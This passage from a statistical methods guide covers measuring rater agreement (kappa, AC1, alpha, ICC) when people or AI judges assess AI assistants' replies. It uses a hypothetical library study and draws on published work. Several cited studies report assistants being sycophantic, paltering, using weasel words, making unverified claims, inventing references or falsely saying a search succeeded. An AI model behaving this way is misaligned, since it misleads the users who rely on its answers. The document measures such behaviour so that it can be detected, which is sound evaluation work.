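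In a very small sample, one transcript can change kappa substantially. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with a researcher on 19 transcripts of spoken conversations about feminism. The two disagreed on one transcript about whether the chatbot had praised the user's insight, and on one about whether it had been sycophantic (so accommodating that it left the user's view unchallenged). Agreement was therefore 94.7% and PABAK 0.895 on both questions, but kappa was 0.00 for praise and 0.64 for sycophancy. Kappa differed because the two agreed that one transcript was not sycophantic, but did not agree that any transcript was free of praise. Frantzi and colleagues call the sycophancy result substantial agreement. However, when a second researcher marked the same 19 transcripts for sycophancy, kappa between that researcher and the AI judge was 0.00.

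### The dispute over which coefficient to report

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa misrepresents raters who nearly always agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendations, explains that when about 90% of ratings fall into one category, kappa and alpha divide by a number close to zero and come out low. It therefore favors AC2. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated rather than repairing kappa.

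The two raters who mark six excerpts at random, without reading any, agree on about 89% of excerpts on average. That gives a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.77 and an AC1 of 0.87. If the library accepted any AC1 above 0.80 as proof of careful rating, it would accept these raters' work.

Kim and colleagues' own results also contain a difference that barely shows up in AC1. Scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 84.7% of the human reviewers' criticisms and 87.6% of the AI reviewers'. AC1 was 0.81 and 0.84, but kappa was 0.12 and 0.47. These figures imply that the scientists jointly rejected roughly 10 of the 568 human criticisms and disagreed on 87, and that they jointly rejected roughly 25 of the 340 AI criticisms and disagreed on 42. They were therefore much more consistent at identifying mistaken criticisms by AI reviewers, so the large gap in kappa reflects a real difference.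 Kim and colleagues made AC1 their main chance-corrected measure because they regarded the low kappas as a known distortion caused by skewed labels.

For honesty ratings, kappa or alpha is the better main coefficient, because a library that screens for misleading replies needs raters who flag the same few excerpts. AC1 suits questions such as how often a second reader would change a routine verdict, but percent agreement is a plainer measure of that. A low kappa based on only a few "yes" ratings is still weak evidence that the raters are poor.

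Some researchers report several measures together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives alpha, kappa and percent agreement, and uses the percentage to help tell inconsistent judging from the effect of skewed labels. The percentage can't do this alone, because random marking also produces high agreement when labels are skewed. It is more useful to report how often the raters both said yes, both said no, or split.

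The library could also include more excerpts that are likely to be dishonest. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately added examples of rare behaviours to their sample, but it remained quite unbalanced. If the library did this, the coefficient would describe the enriched sample, not visitors' ordinary conversations. For the same reason, kappas from studies with different shares of dishonest excerpts are not directly comparable.

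### The intraclass correlation for numerical scores

For scores such as competence from 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between excerpts. The rest comes from differences in how strict the raters are and from everything else, including carelessness and disagreements about particular excerpts.

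A consistency ICC ignores steady differences in strictness, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts them as error. For a single rater, the formulas are:

consistency = excerpt variance / (excerpt variance + leftover variance)

absolute agreement = excerpt variance / (excerpt variance + strictness variance + leftover variance)

Averaging the scores of several raters divides the strictness and leftover variances each by the number of raters. Suppose the library's competence scores have an excerpt variance of 0.50, a strictness variance of 0.25 and a leftover variance of 0.75.

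| | One rater | Mean of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.33 | 0.71 |

All four numbers describe the same scores, so "the ICC was 0.77" is incomplete without saying which form of ICC was used. The library needs absolute agreement if it sets a pass mark or if some assistants might get stricter raters than others; otherwise consistency is enough. The choice between the single-rater and mean-rating ICC depends on whether the library will use one rater's scores or an average. If the pilot has five raters per excerpt but the full study will have one, the single-rater value applies. If a different group of people rates each excerpt, researchers need a one-way ICC, which can't separate differences in raters' strictness from other error.

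Li and colleagues report agreement between two AI models that scored the quality of 391 group discussions. They use ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement for a single rater when the raters are a sample from a larger group. The ICC was 0.790, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.879. Unlike the correlation, this ICC falls when one model is stricter than the other or spreads its scores more widely.

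The ICC also falls when nearly all the scores are alike, as the anaesthetists' ratings of ChatGPT were. Li and colleagues' two models scored 7,925 messages for respect towards the groups affected by a policy and gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, but the ICC was 0.294. The ICC is also a poor choice if the scores are just numbers assigned to unordered labels.

### Intervals and verbal labels

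A coefficient from 100 excerpts is an estimate, and a 95% interval shows how much it might change with a different sample. Bootstrapping can produce this interval for every coefficient described here. A computer draws 100 excerpts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the scores for an excerpt together, and then recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, a study of speech errors, used 5,000 pairs of bootstrap samples to test whether AC1 differed between two conditions. If several excerpts come from the same conversation, the computer should draw whole conversations, because those excerpts tend to resemble each other.

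For the library's first pilot, the standard large-sample formula gives a kappa interval of about −0.07 to 0.65, so the raters might agree no better than chance or be reasonably consistent. These limits are rough, because about 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither of the excerpts that both raters marked yes, and kappa would then be zero or slightly negative. For the second pilot, which had equal numbers of yeses and noes, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95.

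AC1 in the first pilot has a much narrower interval, about 0.85 to 0.97. One hundred excerpts are enough to estimate how often the raters agree, but only ten received at least one yes. The narrow interval is therefore little evidence that the raters recognize dishonesty well.

Many studies describe coefficients in words. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. Other scales use different cutoffs. Ibrahim and colleagues count anything below 0.67 as poor, including their alpha of 0.616 for personal history, which would be substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

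The labels also don't show which coefficient was used. Kim and colleagues' results for evidence in human reviews are "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's. Researchers still use them for AC1. For example, *AnyGroundBench* (2026) had a second person check quality-control decisions about video data, and described AC1 values of 0.782 to 0.947 as substantial to near-perfect agreement.

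A label can also hide how uncertain an estimate is. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* describes an ICC of 0.559 as fair, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.258 to 0.899. And a label can't show whether the agreement is good enough for its purpose. "Moderate" agreement may be adequate for comparing assistants by their averages over many ratings, but far too low for rejecting an assistant because of one excerpt.

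### What to report

A report on the pilot should start with the number of raters and excerpts, how the staff chose them, and whether the raters worked independently. For yes/no answers, it should give separate agreement figures for yes and no, as well as the counts, so that readers can calculate any coefficient. It should then give one main coefficient, chosen before anyone saw the results, with its confidence interval. It should also state the penalties if it uses weighted kappa, the distance measure if it uses alpha, or the form if it uses the ICC.

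The library would therefore write: "Two raters independently judged 100 excerpts. Both said yes to 2 and no to 90, and each said yes to 4 that the other said no to. Agreement was 33% on yes and 96% on no; Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.65)." These results show that the raters need clearer instructions or the pilot needs more dishonest excerpts, and that it's too early to start the full study.

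| Type of data | Coefficient | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered labels, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Falls when one label is rare |
| Yes/no or unordered labels, three or more raters, equal numbers of answers per excerpt | Fleiss' kappa | Falls when one label is rare; can hide one unusual rater |
| Any type of score, any number of raters, some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Needs a distance measure that fits the scale |
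| Yes/no answers with very few yeses | Kappa or alpha, with agreement on yes and on no; AC1 or PABAK only as an addition | AC1 and PABAK can be high when raters share almost no yeses |
| Ordered categories, two raters | Weighted kappa | Depends on the penalties |
| Numerical scores, same raters throughout, used for ranking | Consistency ICC | Ignores differences in strictness |
| Numerical scores, same raters throughout, used with a pass mark | Absolute-agreement ICC | Low when the excerpts are very similar |
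| Numerical scores, different raters for each excerpt | One-way ICC | Can't separate strictness from other error |

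## How much raters agree about AI assistants

The library's first pilot gave a kappa of 0.29. For comparison, agreement figures from other studies range from 0.03, barely better than chance, to 0.89. The lowest come from members of the public who looked for misleading language without seeing background facts. The highest comes from three raters who checked answers against a set of documents.

### Broad questions for online raters

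Contreras compared assistants much as the library plans to, using ordinary readers' ratings of single replies. The 300 replies covered all 25 models, every prompt and the full range of scores from AI judges. The 151 raters came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They practised on two replies, with feedback, and then each rated six replies from the study. This produced 906 ratings, or about three per reply.

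Raters marked their agreement with five statements about each reply, from 1 to 5.

| Trait | What the statement claims about the AI | Reliability for one reply | Reliability for one model's average | Correlation with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | It dealt with the user's own situation, not a generic one | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Deference | It deferred to the user and offered no judgement of its own | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
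| Boldness | It took an original approach | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | It held back from the request | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | It gave more information than the user wanted | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

These traits are close to honesty and competence but not the same. A responsive reply can fit the user's situation perfectly and still give bad advice. A deferential assistant may be flattering the user, which could be dishonest, or leaving a decision to the person who has to make it. None of the statements is about whether anything in the reply is true.

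The reliability figures for one reply are intraclass correlations for the mean of its raters' scores. With three raters per reply, they correspond to a reliability of roughly 0.07 to 0.20 for a single rater.

Contreras estimated the reliability of the models' average ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and adjusting the result upwards because each half contained only half the ratings. Both halves could include ratings of the same reply, so the method doesn't fully test whether the averages would be similar with new replies. Raters were relatively consistent about which replies were verbose, but the models' verbosity averages were among the least reliable, possibly because verbosity depended more on the prompt than on the model.

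Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same statements. Their average ratings for each model correlated with the human averages at a mean of 0.51 across the five traits (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). This correlation shows that the human ratings were not pure noise. It is weaker evidence that either group was right, because people and AI judges can share a bias.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people about something closer to honesty. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. The researchers looked for four kinds in assistants' replies: empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance), paltering (true statements that mislead by omission), weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim) and unverified claims (confident statements without evidence).

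In the first human study, 1,200 people each read one conversation and the definition of one term (empty rhetoric, unverified claims, paltering or weasel words), then answered whether the assistant's reply contained an example. Ten people answered each question about each of the 30 conversations. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

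Liang and colleagues then compared the majority answer with an AI judge's. The two matched on 70% of replies for empty rhetoric and for paltering, 83% for weasel words and 90% for unverified claims. On replies where at least 80% of the people agreed with one another, the AI judge matched the majority every time. That result describes the judge rather than the people, because the researchers selected those replies for agreement. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 replies qualified.

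The second study showed 300 people the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning, and asked whether they agreed. Between 89% and 96% of answers were "agree", depending on the kind of language, and the majority sided with the judge every time. For weasel words, 90% of answers were "agree", although people working alone had agreed barely more than chance. The reasoning may have helped people notice phrases they had overlooked, or it may just have persuaded them, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Showing another group an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

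### Narrower questions for better-informed raters

Raters generally agree more when they know the subject or have something to check the reply against. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had four AI models reply. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, asked about it or expressed suitable uncertainty, and failed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing.

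Fleiss' kappa for the three raters was 0.64, but this depends heavily on including the author as a rater. The author and one clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 replies (kappa 0.88). The two independent clinicians agreed on only 37 (kappa 0.47, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.68). The kappa of 0.47 is the fairer comparison for the library, whose raters won't include the person who wrote the question.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the policy documents supported the answer) and for correctness. Alpha was 0.89 for groundedness, and all three raters gave the same score to about 90% of the answers. For correctness, alpha was 0.69 and all three agreed on 56%, even though the researchers had written a reference answer to every question.

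A whole consultation is harder to score than one answer. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system and practising audiologists (hearing specialists) interviewed the same simulated patients. Four other audiologists, two per transcript, scored the interviews on 21 items without knowing which were the AI's. The intraclass correlation for the overall score was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the mean of two.

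Despite the 0.57, those audiologists usually agreed about which consultation was better. In 115 cases the same rater scored both the AI's consultation and the human's, and in 107 of them the rater scored the AI's higher. But the average gap ranged from 0.64 points on a five-point scale for one rater to 2.34 for another. Raters whose scores agree only moderately can therefore still prefer the same consultation if the difference between the two is large.

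### Comparing the figures

| Study | Task | Raters | Agreement or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Rate five traits of a reply, 1 to 5 | 151 online raters, about three per reply | ICC for the mean rating of a reply: 0.18 to 0.43 |
| Contreras | The same ratings, averaged by model | Median of 37 ratings per model | Split-half reliability: 0.31 to 0.62 |
| Liang and colleagues | Detect four kinds of misleading or empty language, yes or no | 1,200 online participants, ten per question and reply | Alpha: 0.03 to 0.18 |
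| Afrasyab | Judge whether a medical reply handles missing information appropriately, yes or no | Two independent clinicians and the author | Fleiss' kappa: 0.64; the two clinicians alone, Cohen's kappa: 0.47 |
| Farinas and colleagues | Check whether policy documents support an answer, 0 to 2 | Three raters | Alpha: 0.89; Fleiss' kappa: 0.85 |
| Farinas and colleagues | Score the correctness of an answer, 0 to 2 | Three raters | Alpha: 0.69; Fleiss' kappa: 0.52 |
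| Li and colleagues | Score a hearing consultation on 21 items | Four audiologists, two per consultation | ICC for one rater: 0.57; for the mean of two: 0.73 |

These values are not strictly comparable because they come from different formulas, and some describe the reliability of a single rater while others describe that of an average across raters. In the chatbot study, Fleiss' kappa is lower than alpha for the same correctness scores because only alpha counts near misses as partial agreement.

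The coefficients also depend on how varied the replies are. In the audiology study, the AI's consultations scored 1.35 points higher than the humans' on average. If the ICC covers both sets together, some of it reflects that gap, and audiologists scoring eight similar AI systems would probably have a lower ICC. Most of the studies used only 30 to 60 items, so their estimates are imprecise.

The closest comparisons for the library's yes/no question are the alphas from *Machine Bullshit* and the clinicians' kappa of 0.47. The library's 0.29 lies between them, but its interval (−0.07 to 0.65) includes all of those values, so the pilot is too small to show which group its raters resemble.

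### Why raters disagree

Vague wording is a well-supported explanation for disagreement between raters. The same three people rated largely the same exam chatbot answers for groundedness and correctness, but they agreed far more on groundedness. Carelessness or a lack of expertise would probably have lowered agreement on both. On correctness, they often split between 1 and 2, which suggests that they disagreed about how complete an answer had to be for full marks.

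The AI judges in Contreras's study don't get tired or bored, but they also agreed least about deference (an ICC of 0.31 for one judge) and most about guardedness (0.82). A refusal is visible in the transcript, but whether an assistant "deferred" depends on what the reader thinks it should have done instead.

A question can also be clear but not fit the excerpt. Some of the messages that Afrasyab cut in half were requests to rewrite a text or do paperwork, for which medical uncertainty is barely relevant. Four AI judges were unanimous on 56% of replies to these requests, compared with 88% of replies to messages that were too incomplete to answer after the cut. Afrasyab, who sorted the messages, warns against treating this difference as causal because the categories overlapped with other differences between the messages.

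Giving raters a definition helps only if it settles the borderline cases. Participants in *Machine Bullshit* read a definition first, but alpha for weasel words was still 0.03. The instructions to the AI judge list "might" and "could" among the warning signs, but a well-calibrated assistant needs those words whenever it is unsure. The definition gives readers no way to decide whether a particular "might" is evasive or honest.

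Missing facts must have made some questions harder. Participants in *Machine Bullshit* saw only the conversation, although the assistant had private information in some scenarios. In a separate shopping test in the paper, for example, the assistant recommended a vacuum cleaner with an unspecified filter when another definitely had the filter the customer required, and only a reader with the product list could tell.

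But missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Raters agreed less about weasel words than about the other three kinds, although weasel words are visible in the text. Missing facts can even increase agreement, as they did for Assistant C's invented book.

There is less evidence that careless raters explain the low agreement. Liang and colleagues required every participant to explain their ratings in writing, removed people whose explanations made no sense or who finished in under a minute, and still got low alphas. The median participant spent about five minutes on the task. Contreras repeated the main analysis without the fastest raters, and separately without those who did badly on check items, and the results barely changed. That analysis measured how well models' descriptions of themselves matched the ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement. The clinicians and audiologists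 also disagreed, and a lack of interest in the subject is unlikely to be the reason.

Some of the agreement figures are low because the replies varied little, but this doesn't explain the others. For weasel words, the AI judge matched the human majority on 83% of replies, but kappa was only 0.21. Those numbers imply that the judge and the majority both gave the common answer to 24 of the 30 replies and both gave the rare answer to just one.

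Lack of variation among the replies probably does not explain the low agreement on unverified claims. The same calculation shows that the human majority said yes to between 11 and 19 of the 30 replies, and the AI judge matched the majority on 27 of the 30. The replies evidently differed in a way that both could detect, yet alpha was only 0.18. Lack of variation is also unlikely to explain Contreras's low figures, because the replies were chosen to cover the range of the AI judges' scores.

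Raters who understand the question, know the facts and pay attention may still apply different standards. One of Afrasyab's independent clinicians passed 52% of the replies and the other 70%. They agreed on 37 replies, so of the 13 on which they differed, the more lenient clinician must have passed 11 and the stricter one two. Even if they had ranked every reply in the same order, their different pass rates would have limited kappa to about 0.63. Neither clinician was necessarily mistaken, because how much doubt a medical reply should express before it counts as safe is a matter of professional judgement.

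Once ratings are collected, researchers often can't tell whether a rater who disagreed with the others applied a different standard or made an error. In Li and colleagues' study, the audiologist who saw the largest gap between AI and human consultations scored only the ones in Chinese. The researchers can't determine whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed faults that others would have missed. In *Machine Bullshit*, each person judged just one reply, so no one can tell the strict raters from the erratic ones.

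### Noise to average out or information to keep

Researchers usually treat disagreement as noise. Liang and colleagues reduced ten answers to the majority answer, and Contreras averaged the ratings for each model. This makes sense if every reply has a right answer and raters miss it in different directions. Combining answers can also make weak data much more reliable. If an alpha of 0.18 is taken as the reliability of one person's answer, a standard formula gives about 0.69 for the average of ten. This helps explain how the AI judge could match the majority on 90% of unverified claims when individuals agreed so poorly. For weasel words, which had an alpha of 0.03, the reliability of the average of ten would be only about 0.24.

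The argument against a majority vote is that it discards information about disagreement. It records a 6–4 split and a unanimous verdict as the same answer, though a reply that splits the raters would probably divide real users too. A vote can also make one group's standard the official one. Afrasyab's three-person consensus passed 54% of the replies, close to the stricter clinician's 52%, because the author shared that clinician's standard and together they outvoted the other clinician.

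Afrasyab therefore reported results for each independent clinician separately. All four AI judges were clearly too lenient compared with the stricter clinician, but only one was clearly too lenient compared with the other. Reporting only the consensus would have hidden this difference.

A drawback of keeping every disagreement is that it preserves raters' slips and misreadings along with their considered differences. One way to separate them is to give raters some of the same excerpts again a few weeks later. Answers that stay the same probably reflect a rater's standard, and those that change were at least partly noise. Asking raters for their reasons is a quicker check.

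Suppose the library does this for the eight excerpts on which its pilot raters disagreed (these numbers are also invented). In five, one rater had overlooked a line on the fact sheet and changes the answer on seeing it. In the other three, both raters had noticed that the assistant left out a small fee but disagreed about whether it mattered. The library should correct the five mistaken answers. It also has to decide how large an undisclosed fee must be to count as misleading, and add that to the instructions. It should still keep the original answers for the other three excerpts, because if two careful raters disagreed about the fee, visitors may too.

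## Choosing between lay raters, experts and AI judges

Visitors, librarians or an AI judge could rate the library's excerpts. Librarians cost more than visitors, and an AI judge costs very little, so the library needs to know what it would lose by choosing cheaper raters. That depends on which kind of expertise the rating question requires.

### Three kinds of expertise

Subject expertise, or knowledge of the conversation's topic, mainly improves accuracy. For example, a local historian might know that the harbour book Assistant C cited doesn't exist. Subject expertise can also improve agreement, because raters who know the answer don't have to guess. But experts may apply different professional standards, as the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study did.

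Expertise in the rating scheme means knowing how to apply its definitions and scale, including in borderline cases such as the undisclosed fee. It mainly improves agreement between raters, and improves accuracy only if the scheme is sound. For example, raters who have learned to mark every "might" as a weasel word will agree with one another but wrongly penalise well-calibrated answers.

Expertise in AI behaviour means knowing how assistants tend to fail. A rater who knows that assistants sometimes invent references, or say a search succeeded when it found nothing, knows which statements to check. This knowledge should improve accuracy if the rater has a catalogue or search log to check them against. Without one, it may just make the rater suspicious of honest replies as well as dishonest ones. Experience of judging people may be a poor substitute for knowing how assistants fail, since professionals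 such as police officers do little better than anyone else at detecting lies.

### Empathy ratings by experts, crowd workers and AI judges

The closest direct comparison of the three kinds of rater is about empathy, which is hard to define and, like honesty, easy to judge from tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The supporters were people, so the results may not carry over fully to AI assistants. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions. There were 21 questions in total, including how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

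The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior researcher who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 scores. Most of the online crowd workers had rated the conversations for earlier studies. Three AI models also scored everything, and the main results use one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Weighted kappa between pairs of experts had a median of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Between the AI judge and the experts' median score, it was 0.60. Between the crowd and the experts' median score, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. (The paper is inconsistent about these last figures. Its detailed table has a range of 0.12 to 0.70 with the same median, while its discussion puts the median at 0.20.)

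The comparison favours the AI judge in two ways. The median of three experts' scores is steadier than one expert's score, so it is easier to match. The judge's instructions also included three expert-scored conversations from each collection, which most of the crowd workers could not have seen. There were also exceptions to the overall pattern. The crowd was closer to the experts than the AI judge was on whether replies were relevant (0.56 against 0.23). The AI judge's agreement with the experts was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

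Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 are about faults, such as giving unsolicited advice, where a high score is a criticism, so the crowd workers were more generous than the experts on at least 15 of the 18 questions about good qualities. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal problem as something everyone has. One of the four crowd workers agreed, but the other three thought it validated emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more.

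The experts did not necessarily judge better than the crowd how a reply felt to the person who received it. In one collection, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. The crowd's scores agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the recipients may simply have been equally generous, which raises weighted kappa even if they agree no better on which replies are best.

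*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar gap for emotional support written by AI. Across three qualities, agreement between two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and between two laypeople from 0.08 to 0.27. But the laypeople's average agreed with the experts' average at 0.41 to 0.53, so averaging evidently removed much of the laypeople's individual error. In Kumar and colleagues' study, averaging did not bring the crowd up to the experts' level, though the typical conversation in the collection they used to test this had only three crowd ratings.

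### Medical answers rated by laypeople and physicians

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate the same 90 answers. The answers came from three AI models, each given the same 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Raters saw the original question with its three answers in random order, without the models' names, and scored each quality from 1 to 5.

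| Quality | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (clear steps to take) | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

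Laypeople separated the models clearly on actionability and ranked them in the opposite order on ease of understanding, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as uniformly favourable, with little separation between the models. Their description does fit trustworthiness, where the models were only 0.15 points apart, compared with 0.54 for the physicians' ratings of accuracy. But the physicians also barely separated the models on logical consistency.

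The gap between the groups may therefore come from the questions as much as from the raters. The lay instructions explained trustworthiness as whether an answer "sound[s] reliable and believable". All three models' answers could sound reliable while differing in how much they left out. Measuring what medical training adds would require both groups to answer the same question.

This study is so small that it can show very little about laypeople or physicians in general. The ten laypeople had an average age of about 25, and nine of them lived in Europe. Most of the physicians were residents, who were still in specialist training. The average rating had a reliability of about 0.5 for both panels. If a standard formula applies, that corresponds to roughly 0.16 for a single physician's rating and 0.09 for a single layperson's.

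The study's evidence is weakest on whether laypeople trust the more accurate answers. The correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini and 0.03 for ChatGPT. With 30 answers per model, the 95% intervals are about 0.13 to 0.71 and −0.33 to 0.39, so the true correlations could be the same. The researchers calculated 45 correlations of this kind, and eight were statistically significant, though about two would be expected to be significant by chance. These results are a reason to run a larger study, but the library shouldn't base its choice of raters on them.

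### Why an AI judge can match the average and still be wrong

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants help users stay in control of their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important choices to the user. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for specific faults. As a check on the judge, 468 crowd workers scored 900 of the replies, with about five workers per reply. The workers had instructions similar to the judge's and also had to explain the faults they found.

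Agreement between one crowd worker and the average of the others, measured by alpha, was 0.32 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.34). Agreement between o3 and the workers' average was 0.58 (0.54 to 0.62). Sturgeon and colleagues say this supports the quality of AI judges relative to crowd workers, but also that the workers' scores are not the truth about an assistant's behaviour.

A simpler study helps explain how o3 could do this without being more accurate. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people chose the same report 58% of the time, and the AI judge chose the same report as a person 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most people prefer, independently of the others. Two people will then agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a judge that always chooses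 the popular report will agree with a person 70% of the time. The judge can reach 70% without more research expertise than the raters, and it would still reach 70% if the popular report were always the worse one and all its choices were wrong.

Averaging has a similar effect in *HumanAgencyBench*, because it removes much of each worker's individual error. A judge that reproduced only the workers' shared tendencies would come closer to their average than most workers do, including on replies they misjudged in the same way.

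An AI judge can match the average of several people's ratings more closely than those people match each other, and researchers don't always allow for this. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares an AI judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of experts, which favors the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by treating agreement among people as a practical ceiling for the judge. *What Users Cannot See* avoids both mistakes and warns against concluding from such figures that the AI judges outperformed the experts.

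An AI judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI judges could recognise medical answers that left out something important. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and their reasons had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer to address the judge's comments would not have resolved the clinician's concern.

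The judges were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they scored the complete answer higher between 49% and 66% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The judges were two older models and a small one, so stronger models may do better. The results are also limited because another AI model produced the reference verdicts in one of the two datasets, by applying clinicians' criteria, and an AI model decided whether the reasons matched.

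*HumanAgencyBench* offers some indirect evidence on whether expertise in AI behaviour helps raters. When Sturgeon and colleagues read replies that o3 and crowd workers disagreed on, they tended to agree with o3. The researchers know more about AI assistants than most crowd workers do, which may have helped them see faults the workers missed. But they also designed the scoring rules, so their familiarity with those rules could explain the result equally well. They suggest that the workers lacked subject knowledge or time.

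The library could test this more directly by giving the same excerpts and fact sheets to librarians who use AI assistants every day and to librarians who never do. Some of the replies would contain invented references or false claims about searches. If the daily users catch more of these without wrongly flagging more of the honest replies, it is worth paying for raters who are familiar with assistants.

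### Training, practice items and attention checks

Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowd workers does not close the gap with experts. They base this on one collection of conversations, rated by eight crowd workers who had up to an hour's training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. On whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, these workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts.

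The results in the same table are more favourable to training. The median kappa between crowd and experts was higher in this collection (0.51) than in the other three (0.19 to 0.35), although only one worker rated each conversation. When rating whether replies showed warmth or concern, the trained workers matched the experts' median score better than the experts matched one another. The collections use different questions and scales, so training may not explain the higher agreement, but the results don't show that training fails.

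Training doesn't guarantee high agreement among experts either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, in which raters compare and discuss their scores, their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.45 to 0.64. The study had no comparison group of experts who scored without calibration, so how much calibration helped is unknown.

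Practice items help raters learn the scheme and reveal misunderstandings before they affect the results. The library should choose them from excerpts outside the main study, include borderline cases such as the undisclosed fee, and explain the correct answer to each. If the library's answer is wrong, though, every rater will learn the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that crowd workers tend not to read complicated guidelines, so the most important rules belong in the question itself.

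Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, catch people who aren't reading, but not careful readers who don't know that a book is invented. Sturgeon and colleagues used attention checks, and alpha between one worker and the rest was still 0.32. The library should set its rule for excluding raters in advance and shouldn't exclude people just for disagreeing with the majority, because that would raise agreement by removing honest differences of opinion.

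Raters shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that users' evaluations of AI models reflected the users' expectations more than the models' performance. The people who rescored the participants' work for that study weren't shown the model's name or what the participants had been told about it. In the library study, the staff who held the conversations know which assistant is which, so other people should do the rating.

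### Choosing raters and dividing the budget

Lay raters are the right choice when the library wants to know what visitors think of a reply, such as whether they find it clear or would trust it. The raters should resemble the library's visitors in age, language and familiarity with computers. Training should cover little beyond how to use the scale, since visitors who have learned the librarians' standards no longer represent other visitors. The library will need other evidence to find out whether an assistant deserves the trust these raters give it.

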